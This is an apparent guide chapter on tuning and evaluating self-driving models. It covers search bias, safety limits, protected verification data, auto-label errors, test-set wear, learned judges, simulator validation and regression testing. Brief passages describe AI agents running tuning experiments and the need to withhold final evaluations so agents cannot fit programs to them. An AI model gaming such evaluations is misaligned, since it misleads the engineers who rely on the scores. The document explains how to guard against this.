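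Chen also reports two difficulties. Waymo first had to build a realistic evaluation, because the search would otherwise pick networks that did well only in the test. The method also favours networks that improve early, so it can discard settings that would have done better in the long run. To counter this, Waymo let networks compete only within separate subgroups and gave unusual ones an advantage. Waymo (2020) later applied a similar search to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of lidar recordings.

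Waymo's *AutoML* (2019) describes a search over network structures for a model that labels each lidar point as an object such as a car, a pedestrian or a tree. Fully training one candidate took several days, so the engineers designed a smaller substitute task that took hours. They then tried more than 10,000 structures in two weeks. The search would otherwise have taken over a year on Google's computing cluster. Some of the resulting networks were 20–30% faster than the previous ones at the same quality, and others made 8–10% fewer errors at the same speed.

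The hard part was finding a substitute task that ranked structures in roughly the same order as the real one, and the engineers tried several before they succeeded. A mismatch would be easy to miss during the search, because scores on the substitute would keep rising. A company can check for it by fully training a few structures from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking.

### Tuning by AI agents

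Since then, researchers have started to use AI agents for the search. These are language models that propose experiments, write code and read the results. Techzine's *AI agents take over robot training at Nvidia* reports that agents taught robots tasks such as installing graphics cards, with success rates of about 99%. Researchers mainly reviewed what the agents had produced overnight. In driving, *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) uses experience from earlier rounds to guide how agents build the next set of training data for perception.

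*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what can go wrong. Two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on software that detects collisions in dashcam video. The agents chose the software's structure as well as its training settings. The best combination scored an average precision of 0.9245, and Li says no human had proposed it.

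For most of that time, the experiments were faulty. The evaluation code used the wrong division of the data, so it scored 8,730 experiments on a contaminated test set. The training code ignored the agents' choices of loss function (the formula that measures error during training) and of how to combine information from different video frames. The clips were also processed differently in evaluation than in training. Over three days of repairs, the best score rose from 0.8478 to 0.9245.

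The agents were good at repairing crashes, with 52 of their 64 attempts working the first time, but these faults caused no crash. Each experiment finished and returned a believable score, and people had to debug the program to discover that it was not doing what the agents had asked. An engineer may get suspicious when changing a setting has no effect, but only if they are looking at individual results.

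Li's figures need some caution, because this is one person's paper about a tool he makes, and scores in different parts of it don't match. After 50 experiments, the agents had reached 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. However, Li starts counting the agents' 50 after the last repair, by which time they had spent weeks learning which structures worked, a head start that random search didn't have.

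### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even if the search code has no faults, the winning setting's score overstates its quality. Every score depends partly on chance, because training starts from random values and the held-out set is only a sample of driving conditions. The setting with the highest score is likely to have benefited from chance as well as being good.

Suppose a program tries 100 equally good settings, and chance shifts each score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the 100 scores will be on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning setting will look about 1.25 points better than it is.

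| Equally good settings tried | Expected overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 0.77 points |
| 100 | 1.25 points |
| 1,000 | 1.62 points |
| 10,000 | 1.93 points |

The table assumes that luck affects each setting's score independently. If an easy test set raises every score equally, it does not change which setting scores highest.

Trying many settings and submitting the best can defeat an automatic rule for accepting new models. Suppose the company knows the deployed model's true score, and the rule accepts any candidate that scores at least one point higher. A single setting that is no better than the deployed one has a 2.3% chance of passing. If the program tries 100 such settings and submits the best, the chance is $1-0.977^{100}$, or about 90%.

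Usually some settings really are better, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality varies between settings with standard deviation $\tau$ and luck with standard deviation $\sigma$, both normally distributed, the real part is on average

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

With both at 0.5 points, the best of 100 settings appears to beat the average setting by 1.77 points but really beats it by only about 0.89 points, or half as much. The search was still worth running.

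Li's experiments were exposed to this problem because the agents compared settings on a validation set of only about 150 videos. The correlation between the settings' ranks on the validation and test sets was 0.71, so the order changed noticeably between the two sets.

### A fresh set for the winner

The remedy is to test the winner on data the search did not use. Chance still affects that score, but is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Chen used a third dataset, separate from those used to train the networks and to compare them. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving model openpilot, keeps three benchmarks out of both training and selection, and states where its training logs overlap with two of them.

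The program should submit only one setting to the fresh set. If engineers test the top five and keep the best, the bias returns, by up to about 0.58 points. Reusing the set for many releases has a similar effect. If AI agents do the tuning, the company also has to keep them from reading the results. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) withholds the final evaluation from the coding agent that improves its control programs, so that the agent can't adjust the programs to fit that evaluation.

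A large gap between the search score and the fresh score may mean that the company ran too many trials on too little data or divided the data incorrectly.

### Hard limits on safety

A single blended score lets a tuner trade safety for something else. One way to make this harder is to multiply by the safety terms instead of averaging them in. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula used by NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark:

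$$\text{score} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoided a collision, and DAC measures whether it stayed on the drivable area. The terms in the fraction cover time to collision, comfort and progress. If NC or DAC is zero, the score is zero regardless of the other terms.

This protects only the score of a single scene. Suppose one setting scores 0.90 in each of 1,000 scenes. Another scores 0.92 in 995 of them and causes a collision in the other five, so its average is 0.915. A tuner that compares averages will choose the setting with five collisions. The company therefore needs separate limits on the number of collisions, missed pedestrians and other serious errors, so that gains elsewhere cannot offset them.

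A setting can also pass a limit by luck. SMIRK, the demonstration braking system, allowed its detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians. A detector with a true miss rate of 7.5% has better than a one in four chance of passing a test with 1,000 pedestrians, and a long search will probably produce a setting that passes this way. The company should check the limit again on the fresh set and require a miss rate far enough below 7% to allow for chance.

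When a company tunes settings on a real vehicle, the safety limits have to hold during the search too. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, tuned a self-driving car's steering and speed controller in simulation and on a test vehicle without the car leaving the track or breaking any other safety limit. Their method assumes a maximum rate at which a safety measure can change as a setting changes, and the safety guarantee fails if that rate is set too low. For example, if the car is 30 centimetres off its path, the limit is 50 and the error can grow by at most 10 centimetres per unit of the setting, the tuner can safely change the setting by up to two units.

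Some safeguards can be placed where the tuner cannot change them. In its August 2026 account, Waymo describes a separate system on the car that checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop". Such a system could also hide a bad setting by correcting the mistakes it causes, so a tuning test should count how often the system intervenes.

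### Approved ranges

Engineers can also restrict the program to a range for each setting. If the winning value is at the edge of its range, it is worth checking, because the range may be too narrow or the score may reward something unwanted.

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) limits settings to ranges in a simulated car whose passengers can ask for a different driving style. A language model turns a request such as "Please be quick" into whole numbers from 1 to 10 for six cost weights. The passenger sees a plain description of the change and has to confirm it. The language model can't change one weight, which puts a very large penalty on any path with an estimated collision probability above a fixed threshold of 5%.

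The ranges are looser than they look, because the software converts each number $\lambda_i$ into a real weight by dividing it by the mean of all six:

$$\omega_i = \hat{\omega}_i\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\bar{\lambda}}$$

where $\hat{\omega}_i$ is a standard value chosen by experts. Suppose all six numbers are 5 and the language model raises the one for keeping up speed to 10. The mean rises to 5.83, so the weight on smaller collision risks falls by 14%, although its own number is still 5. The passenger has confirmed a faster ride and has no way to see this. Across all combinations, a weight can vary from 0.12 to 4 times its standard value. The language model's instructions also allow 0, which would switch a weight off.

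The allowed range for each weight should apply to the value the planner actually uses. Six weights with ten levels each give a million combinations, and some may be unsafe even if each weight is within a range that is safe on its own. Engineers can at least test the 64 combinations in which every weight is at its minimum or maximum.

### A log of every trial

To judge the winning settings, a reviewer needs to know how many others were tried, including in runs that crashed or were stopped early. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), an AI agent has to state its hypothesis, its settings and a numerical result that would count as failure before each run, so it can't invent an explanation afterwards. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), agents can edit only a marked block of code, and the system stores the method, settings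 and result of each trial.

These records are hard to reconstruct later. Only 1,337 of Li's 10,469 completed experiments have fully readable settings, and 78% lack a reliable record of which agent proposed them.

The log should also contain the settings the training program used, which may differ from the ones the tuner requested. One way to check this before the search is to change one setting at a time to an extreme value, keep everything else the same, including the random starting values, and confirm that the result changes. This takes a run or two per setting and would probably have exposed two of Li's four faults on the first day.

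## Evaluating on data the pipeline cannot influence

A fresh test set corrects for luck in a search over settings, but its scores can still be misleading if the pipeline helped make it. The pipeline's software chooses which logs to keep, and its auto-labeller may have written the test labels. Every test result that reaches the developers or the tuning program also affects the next model. Each of these can raise a model's score without improving the car's driving.

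### Why a random split is not enough

Public driving datasets usually assign each whole recording to either training or testing. Splitting frames at random doesn't work because near-identical neighbouring frames would end up in both sets.

Separating training and evaluation recordings by time may not be enough if the cars drove the same streets repeatedly. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found this problem in two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, which researchers use to train models that map nearby lane lines, road edges and crossings from the car's sensor data. In nuScenes, about 80% of validation samples and 85% of test samples are within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures are 45% and 42%. A model can score well on these samples by recognising a building and recalling the map that went with it in training.

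The researchers then divided the data by location and retrained the leading methods. Some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, and some design choices that had seemed important mattered less. The second finding is more worrying for automatic tuning, because it means a leaky test can lead the tuner to choose the wrong setting as well as inflate the right one's score.

How much this matters depends on where the fleet will drive. If a robotaxi service stays in one district and trains on its streets, a test on those streets is fair until they change, for example when lanes are repainted. But the test provides no evidence about how the service would perform in a new district. The researchers offer one split in which the training and test data come from different streets in the same cities, and another in which they come from different cities. A company that plans to expand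 needs both.

Test recordings are independent if they share no drive, place or vehicle with the recordings used for training and tuning. Separate dates help because roadworks and parked cars can stay in place for days. Separate vehicles help because a scratched lens or a slightly tilted lidar affects every recording from the same car, and a model can learn to compensate for the defect.

Labels also need an independent source, one that is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the model. This rules out the auto-labeller that wrote the training labels. Human labels that began as machine suggestions are only partly independent, because reviewers tend to accept the suggestions. The people who gather and label the test data should not be the people who build the model.

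### Who gathers the verification data

AMLAS, the York safety-case method, uses three datasets and reserves one, the verification data, for engineers who are sufficiently independent of the developers. The verification team must log how it prevented the developers from seeing this data.

Hawkins and colleagues write that collecting verification data takes "a different mindset", because the aim is to find realistic ways to make the model fail. Ordinary driving rarely combines several difficulties. They give the example of a car approaching on the wrong side of an icy road, in fog and rain, while the vehicle has its high beam on. A development set meant to represent normal driving will probably not contain this, but a verification set should contain cases like it. The team has to be selective, because the number of combinations grows quickly. For a road-sign classifier, 43 signs, seven times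 of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion already give 16,856 combinations.

Test cases are kept secret because developers can fix a known case without fixing the problem behind it. If they learn that the model missed a man carrying a ladder at a certain junction, they can add that recording to the training data. The model will then pass that test, but it may still miss people carrying ladders elsewhere.

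Under AMLAS, the independence of the verification engineers should be proportionate to how critical the model is. For more critical models, they may need to belong to a different team or organisation. A pedestrian detector for a driverless car is presumably among the most critical.

In an automated pipeline, the rule has to cover software as well as people. Log-selection software searches for the same difficult recordings that the verification team wants, and it could copy them into the training data without anyone noticing. It is safer to reserve whole drives, areas and vehicles before the selection software runs, and to store their recordings where the pipeline has no access.

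A test set chosen for its difficulty can't show how often the model fails on the road. If a detector misses 12% of pedestrians in a collection of scenes with fog, ice and ladders, its miss rate in normal traffic could be 1% or 3%. To estimate that rate, the company also needs a random sample of ordinary driving, which should be just as well hidden from the pipeline.

### When the model and the labels miss the same people

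Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians and the auto-labeller misses 200 of them, most of them far away or half hidden, so the label file lists 9,800. The model under test misses the same 200 and 50 others. A better model finds the 200 and misses only the 50.

| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians it really misses | 250 of 10,000 | 50 of 10,000 |
| True miss rate | 2.5% | 0.5% |
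| Misses according to the auto-labels | 50 of 9,800 | 50 of 9,800 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| False detections according to the auto-labels | 0 | 200 |

The test understates the first model's miss rate by a factor of five. The better model finds 200 more people, and the test counts each of them as a false alarm. An automatic rule that compares the two models on this test would keep the first.

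The size of this distortion depends on how far the errors overlap. If the auto-labeller misses a share $a$ of pedestrians, the model misses a share $m$, and both miss a share $j$, then the measured miss rate is

$$m_{\text{measured}} = \frac{m-j}{1-a}$$

In the example this is (2.5% − 2%) / 98%, or 0.5%. If the two systems' errors were unrelated, they would both miss only $a \times m$, or five people in 10,000, and the formula would give $m$, the true 2.5%. Even a fairly poor auto-labeller can therefore give a correct miss rate if its errors are unrelated to the model's. A good one can give a rate that is far too low if it misses the same people as the model, which is likely when the model was trained on that auto-labeller's output.

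When a new model produces many more "false" detections than the old one, a person can detect part of the problem with little effort by looking at 50 of them in the video. In this example, all 50 would be real pedestrians. This check cannot reveal pedestrians that both models missed.

Apollo's published comparison with Uber's model used labels of this kind, from a dataset Xu and colleagues call "auto-annotated". If Apollo's perception misplaced a van by the same amount throughout, the displacement error would not reflect it. If perception lost track of the van behind a lorry, there would be no later path to compare the prediction with, and this difficult case would probably drop out of the test. The comparison may still rank the models correctly, because all of them were tested against the same labels. The 0.77-metre figure is a weaker measure of how far predictions are from where vehicles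 really went.

### Correcting the score with a small human sample

A company that can't have people label everything can combine a large but biased automatic test with a small, accurate human one, using the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). People check a small random sample, the company measures how far the automatic results are off in that sample, and it corrects the large automatic result by this amount.

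As in a label audit, the sample can't come from the label file. The company can use short clips of driving instead and determine for each one whether the model missed a pedestrian. Let $f(X)$ be 1 if the auto-labels show a miss in clip $X$ and 0 if they don't, and let $Y$ be the same judgement by a person who labelled the clip from scratch. With $N$ clips that only software has checked, $\tilde{X}_1$ to $\tilde{X}_N$, and $n$ clips that people have checked too, the estimate of the true miss rate is

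$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i)-Y_i\bigr)$$

and the 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f}}{N}}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the disagreement between software and people, and $\hat{\sigma}^2_{f}$ is the variance of the automatic results.

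Suppose the auto-labels show a miss in 500 of 100,000 clips, or 0.5%. People check another 2,000 clips and find 38 with a miss that the auto-labels didn't show, with no disagreements in the other direction. The average of $f-Y$ is therefore −1.9 percentage points, and the corrected miss rate is 0.5 + 1.9, or 2.4%. The variances of $f-Y$ and $f$ are 0.0186 and 0.0050, which gives a margin of 0.6 points. The true rate is probably between 1.8% and 3.0%, well above the automatic figure of 0.5%.

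The gain in precision is modest here. The 2,000 human-checked clips alone would have given about 2.4% ± 0.7, so adding the 100,000 automatic results improved precision only as much as about 500 more human checks would have. Most of the misses were shared errors, and the auto-labels contain no information about those. If people had found only 10 disagreements at the same total miss rate, the margin would shrink to 0.3 points, which would otherwise take about 8,800 human-checked clips. The method therefore saves the most labour when the auto-labels are already good, and its main benefit otherwise is showing that they are bad.

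Very poor automatic results can even make the estimate less precise. Suppose the software flagged 5% of clips because of shadows that had nothing to do with missed pedestrians. The margin would then be 1.2 points, worse than the 0.7 from human checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the automatic results a weight, $\lambda$, chosen to suit their quality. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is

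$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i-\lambda f(X_i)\bigr)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 gives an estimate based only on the human checks. For any weight fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the software is biased.

This works only if both groups of clips are random samples of the same kind of driving, so the company can't have people check only low-confidence clips and then apply the basic formula. Neither the auto-labeller nor the tested model can have been trained on either group. As in label audits, the corrected rate will be too low if the checkers overlook pedestrians, and similar clips provide less information than the same number spread over many drives.

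The interval also fails when disagreements are very rare. If people check 2,000 clips and find none, the formula gives a correction of exactly zero with no uncertainty, even though the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 0.15%.

### How a test set wears out

A human-labelled test set is expensive, so a company will want to use it for many releases. Each time it does, the developers learn something about what passes. After enough attempts, they or their tuning program may produce a model that passes because it suits that particular set.

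*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) shows how large a test set has to be to withstand this. Continuous integration means testing software automatically each time a developer submits a change, and the ease.ml/ci system does this for machine learning models. One team provides the test set and writes a condition, such as a minimum accuracy. The system then tests each new model and reports whether it meets the condition.

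The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured share is likely to be from the true one. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of exceeding it, a single test needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

cases. For an error of one percentage point ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) and a failure probability of 0.001, that is about 38,000.

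Now suppose the company uses the same test set for $H$ releases. If it fixes all the models in advance, or hides the results from the developers, it can allow each test a failure probability of $\delta/H$ and keep the probability of any failure within $\delta$. If the developers see each result before they design the next model, the number of possible histories doubles with each result, reaching $2^H$ after $H$ releases. Each history could lead to a different model, and the test set has to be large enough to be reliable for all of them, so the failure probability allowed for each is $\delta/2^H$.

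| Use of the test set | Term in the logarithm | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One release | $2/\delta$ | about 38,000 |
| 32 releases, fixed in advance | $2\cdot 32/\delta$ | about 55,000 |
| 32 releases, each designed after earlier results | $2\cdot 2^{32}/\delta$ | about 149,000 |

Renggli and colleagues get slightly lower figures for the last two rows, 51,868 and 145,443, because they limit the error in only one direction.

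There are over four billion possible histories after 32 releases, but the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of that count, so each additional release adds about 3,500 cases. Using a new set of 55,000 cases for every release would require almost 1.8 million in total.

These figures assume that the developers learn only whether the model passed. If they see a score with 100 possible values, there are $100^H$ possible histories, and each release adds about 23,000 cases instead of 3,500. If they can look at the failed cases, the calculation no longer applies. A dashboard that shows engineers verification scores by weather and object type can therefore use up a test set quickly.

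The test set can be smaller if it is replaced as soon as a model passes. Until then, the developers know only that every earlier attempt failed, so there is one possible history of results at each step, and 55,000 cases are enough for up to 32 attempts. The system counts the attempts and raises an alarm when the set is used up. The developers can then use the old set for training and tuning.

An error of one percentage point is far too large when measuring a miss rate of about 0.5%. With Hoeffding's inequality, reducing the error to 0.1 points takes 100 times as many cases, or 3.8 million for a single release. The inequality allows for the worst case, a rate near 50%. If the company can assume a rate of about 0.5%, the usual normal approximation gives about 54,000 cases. Renggli and colleagues likewise use tighter bounds where they know that results vary little. When the aim is only to compare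 a new model with an old one, they can also save labels by having people label only the cases on which the two differ. In their example, with at most 10% of predictions differing, that takes 2,188 labels per new model. This comparison leaves out every pedestrian that both models miss, so it can't replace a test of the miss rate itself.

In a trial on a text-classification contest, the researchers applied three versions of the pass condition to eight successive models. All three ended with the seventh model accepted, although the developer would have wanted the eighth. The test accuracies supported choosing the seventh. The trial was small and did not involve driving, but it shows the kind of mistake that a protected test set is meant to prevent.

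### Waymo's Critic as a judge

A model trained to judge driving, such as Waymo's Critic, can also replace the human labels. Waymo wrote in August 2026 that without a good Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo also says that the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all come from the same foundation model, which it adapts to each task and then compresses into smaller versions.

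The risk is again that the Driver, Simulator and Critic share an error. Suppose the foundation model tends to misclassify a person crouching beside a car as luggage. The Driver may pass too close, the Simulator may produce few realistic crouching people, and the Critic may not flag the pass, so all three results would agree.

The overlap may be only partial. Waymo trains the Critic for a different task, and judging a finished manoeuvre is often easier than choosing one. The foundation model also outputs objects and road layout in a readable form, so software can check some of the Critic's verdicts with simple geometry. Waymo also collects feedback from riders and communities to help find problems. How much these things reduce the overlap would have to be measured, and Waymo gives no figures for how often the Critic misses bad driving or flags good driving.

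The separate layer on the car that checks the Driver's paths is a safeguard, but it doesn't test the Critic, and its independence may be limited. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and, in its December 2025 account, says the foundation model's outputs include signals for validating paths. If the layer depends on the foundation model to detect objects, it can't reject a path through a pedestrian whom that model didn't detect. Waymo doesn't explain in either account whether the layer has its own perception.

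A judge needs more frequent testing if the Driver also learns from it, as in Waymo's inner loop. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drives contain bad driving and the judge catches 90 of them. The judge penalises those 90, so training removes 80 of them, but it removes none of the ten the judge missed. Twenty bad drives remain, and the judge catches only ten. Measured by the judge, bad driving fell by 89%, but it really fell by 80%. The judge's catch rate has also dropped from 90% to 50%, although nobody changed the judge. A catch rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how well the judge will do afterwards.

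A company can measure that rate by having experts assess a random sample of drives without seeing the judge's verdicts. It should sample heavily from approved drives, because those contain the faults the judge missed. If the company knows how heavily it sampled each group, it can weight the results to match and correct the judge's overall score as it would a miss rate. It also makes sense to keep a second judge that is never used in training, built from different data and, if possible, a different model.

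### Testing a simulator against the road

Simulators raise the same problem on a larger scale, because the company uses them in place of real driving. Hawkins and colleagues note that a simulator used to generate data may need its own assurance process, similar to the qualification of development tools in aviation. They also want engineers to record the simulator's configuration so that others can repeat the tests.

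Some experts doubt that companies do enough of this. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the American road safety regulator, calls it "the ultimate in hubris" to both build and validate such simulators with simulated data. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that "AI talking to AI" leaves no ground truth. Waymo replied that its cars have had a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over 127 million miles. That record comes from real driving, but it covers versions that are already on the road, so it can't show whether the simulator is right about the next one.

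The self-driving truck company Waabi has given a more direct answer. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports that its simulator, Waabi World, reached a realism score of 99.7%. Urtasun is Waabi's founder and chief executive. The test compares a real drive with a simulated copy:

1. Engineers recreate a recorded scene in the simulator, including the road, the weather and what the other vehicles were doing.
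2. The simulator starts from that scene and then runs in a closed loop for some tens of seconds. The same release of the driving software controls the virtual truck, and the other vehicles react to it.
3. Software measures the distance between the paths of the real and the virtual truck.
4. The score is one minus the average relative distance, times 100.

Comparing individual drives is a good idea because, as Urtasun points out, a simulator could produce the right number of hard brakes for the wrong reasons. On the road, the truck might brake for scraps of tyre that it mistakes for an obstacle, while in the simulator it might brake for pedestrians who aren't there. The totals would match, but the simulator would be no use for finding out what causes the braking.

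The 99.7% score is harder to interpret. In TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun explains it as an error of about 10 centimetres when the truck advances 30 metres. Waabi uses snippets of about 20 seconds, in which a truck travelling at 30 metres per second covers 600 metres. If the error is relative to the distance covered, it could reach 0.3% of 600 metres, or 1.8 metres. An error of that size hardly matters along the lane, but sideways it is about half a lane. A simulated truck that missed a lane change would finish about 3.7 metres to the side of the real one, which is only 0.6% of the distance. Urtasun doesn't report sideways errors separately or give a crude simulator's score for comparison, so it's unclear how difficult 99.7% is to achieve.

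The average may also conceal lower scores in the cases that matter most. Urtasun's article shows five example scenarios with scores between 99.0% and 99.8%, all of them lane changes, exits or merges. TTNews reports that Waabi ran many thousands of snippets, some with hard braking, but neither source gives results for the hard-braking ones. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at rival company Wayve, called 99.7% "a strong result" but said its significance was unclear without technical details.

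Waabi wants the simulator mainly for dangerous situations that its trucks almost never meet. Paired tests can't cover these, because there is no real drive to compare with. A close match on ordinary lane changes makes it more plausible that the simulator handles a near-collision correctly, but doesn't prove that it does.

### Combining simulated and real drives

Paired drives have another use that doesn't require the simulator to be nearly perfect. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, treat simulator results as the cheap, biased measurement and real drives as the expensive, accurate one, and correct the first with the second. The method is closely related to the correction of auto-labels above. If $F$ is the measure on the road, $\rho$ its correlation with the simulated measure, $n$ the number of paired drives and $k$ the number of drives that exist only in simulation, the variance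 of the best estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\text{Var}(F)$$

When simulated drives far outnumber real ones, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the variance by almost half, so each real drive is as informative as about two without the simulator. A correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. The company can therefore use the correlation to measure how useful its simulator is for a particular purpose, which it can't do with a general realism score. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a similar correction for robots that handle objects, with a small number of paired trials.

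Pairs can be scarce for a new software version, which has driven few real miles. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) use data from other sources, such as earlier versions, other cities or unrelated simulations, to help train a network that predicts the real result. This data doesn't enter the final estimate, which uses only scenarios from the conditions in which the new version will drive. Real measurements that the network did not train on correct its errors. In tests on driving and robot arms, the variance fell by up to 38.4%. In the best case, about 620 real measurements gave an estimate as precise as 1,000 would have given without the network.

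These methods estimate averages, and *Sim2Val* stresses that validation also has to cover rare extremes and known kinds of failure. A thousand paired drives will probably contain no collision, so they can't show whether simulated collisions correspond to real ones. The company can instead use a measure that doesn't require a crash, such as the shortest time to collision in each drive, but it then needs separate evidence that this measure predicts actual crashes.

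## Testing a new model against the one already on the road

A test on protected data estimates how often a new model fails. Before a release, the company also needs to know where it fails, because a model with a lower failure rate can still fail in situations that the deployed version handles correctly. The overall failure rate doesn't reveal these regressions, so engineers have to run both versions through the same situations and compare the results one by one.

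### Fixed failures and new ones

Suppose a company runs both versions through 10,000 scenarios. The old version fails 100 and the new one fails 80, which looks like an improvement of a fifth. Matching the results scenario by scenario gives this table:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 50 | 50 |

The new version fixed 50 failures and added 30, leaving 80 in total. A version that fixed 20 and added none would also have left 80, but it would have been much easier to approve.

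McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, checks whether the improvement could be luck. It ignores the 9,920 scenarios in which the two versions had the same result. If they were equally good overall, each of the other 80 would be as likely to be a fix as a regression, like the toss of a coin. With $b$ fixes and $c$ regressions, the test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(50-30)^2}{80} = 5.0$$

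Chance alone would produce a value this high only about 2.5% of the time, so the new version is probably better on average. Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the company had treated the two totals as separate samples, it would have calculated a probability of about 13% and might have concluded that nothing had changed.

The calculation assumes that the 80 scenarios are independent, but often they aren't. If a company generates 25 versions of one junction by varying the speed of an oncoming car, a single improvement can count as 25 fixes. Engineers should group the changes by cause before running the test.

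Some of the 30 regressions may also be noise, because other road users can behave differently from one closed-loop simulation run to the next. Suppose 200 of the scenarios have a 10% chance of failure with either version. If each version runs once, about 18 of the 200 will look like regressions and another 18 like fixes, although both versions are equally likely to fail. The company can detect this by repeating each apparent regression, say 20 times with each version. Missed regressions are harder to correct. If a scenario's failure rate has risen from 1% to 20%, a single run of each version will usually show two passes, so the company will see no reason to repeat it.

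### Sorting the new failures by severity

McNemar's test counts a needless stop and a collision as one failure each. Suppose engineers sort the 80 changed scenarios by how serious the failure is:

| Type of failure | Fixed | New |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh braking or a needless stop | 38 | 20 |
| Broken traffic rule or blocked road, with nobody in danger | 10 | 7 |
| Collision or dangerously close pass | 2 | 3 |

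The new version gives a smoother ride and breaks fewer rules, but it has one more dangerous failure than the old one. A statistical test can't determine whether that matters. Even if all five dangerous scenarios had been regressions, the coin-toss calculation would give a probability of 6%, so a rule that blocks a release only when the probability is below the usual 5% would still have allowed the release.

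A person therefore has to look at each dangerous regression, find its cause and decide whether it blocks the release. Software can first sort the cases by impact speed, smallest gap or the rule the car broke. With three cases to examine instead of 10,000, this is one of the quickest forms of model review. The company should write the severity scale before it sees the results, because engineers who want to release a version may otherwise find reasons to call its failures minor.

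### Why retraining causes regressions

A neural network uses the same parameters for every situation, so training that improves its response to roadworks can also change its response to cyclists. Regressions, which are scenarios the old network passed and the new one fails, also arise by chance. Two networks that start training from different random values will fail some different scenarios, even with the same data and settings. If each fails 100 scenarios and 60 of those are the same, replacing one with the other causes 40 regressions. A company can measure how many regressions chance causes by training its existing model a second time from different random values. If a new model causes about that many, the new data probably isn't the reason, but they are still failures once the model is on the road.

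One way to reduce them is to penalise the new network for departing from the old one where the old one was right. If $x_i$ is a training example, $y_i$ its label, $\ell$ the ordinary training error and $D$ a measure of how far the two networks' outputs differ, training minimises

$$L = \sum_i \Bigl[\ell\bigl(f_{\text{new}}(x_i),\,y_i\bigr) + \lambda\, w_i\, D\bigl(f_{\text{new}}(x_i),\,f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

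where $w_i$ is 1 if the old network's output was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the new network has to resemble the old one. If it is too high, the new network has little room to improve.

This method has a serious weakness in an automated pipeline, because it uses the labels to determine where the old network was right. If the auto-labeller and the old network both missed a pedestrian, the training program counts the miss as correct and penalises the new network for finding the person. The penalty should apply only to examples with human or well-checked labels.

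Another way is to average the outputs of several networks, which reduces the random variation between training runs. Suppose the score for a certain pedestrian varies from one training run to the next, following a normal distribution whose mean is one standard deviation above the detection threshold. A single retrained network has a 16% chance of missing that pedestrian. Averaging four such networks halves the standard deviation and lowers the chance to 2.3%. Four networks need four times the computing power, which a car may not have, although engineers can train one smaller network to imitate the average. Averaging doesn't help with pedestrians whose typical score is below the threshold.

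### One test for every past incident

Neither method prevents every regression, so the company also needs a permanent library of scenarios in which its software has failed before. Every incident on the road, and every serious failure in testing, adds at least one test. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Engineers rebuild the situation from the log, including the road, the other traffic and the starting speed of the car.
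2. They write a pass condition in terms of what the car must do. "Stays stopped until the bus has folded in its stop arm" is better than "follows the path of the corrected version", because a later version may find another safe path.
3. They run the version that had the incident. If it passes, the test doesn't reproduce the problem and needs more work.
4. They add variations, such as a different approach direction, a wet road or a vehicle waiting behind.
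5. Every future version has to pass, and nobody can delete a test without recording a reason.

The third step is easy to skip, but without it a library can fill with tests that no version would fail. The variations prevent a repair that works only at one junction. Some of them should be kept hidden from the developers and the training software, as the verification data is in AMLAS.

A library covers only the kinds of failure someone has already found and recorded. A perfect score means old mistakes haven't returned in the tested form. Like any test set chosen for its difficulty, the library can't show how often the software fails on the road.

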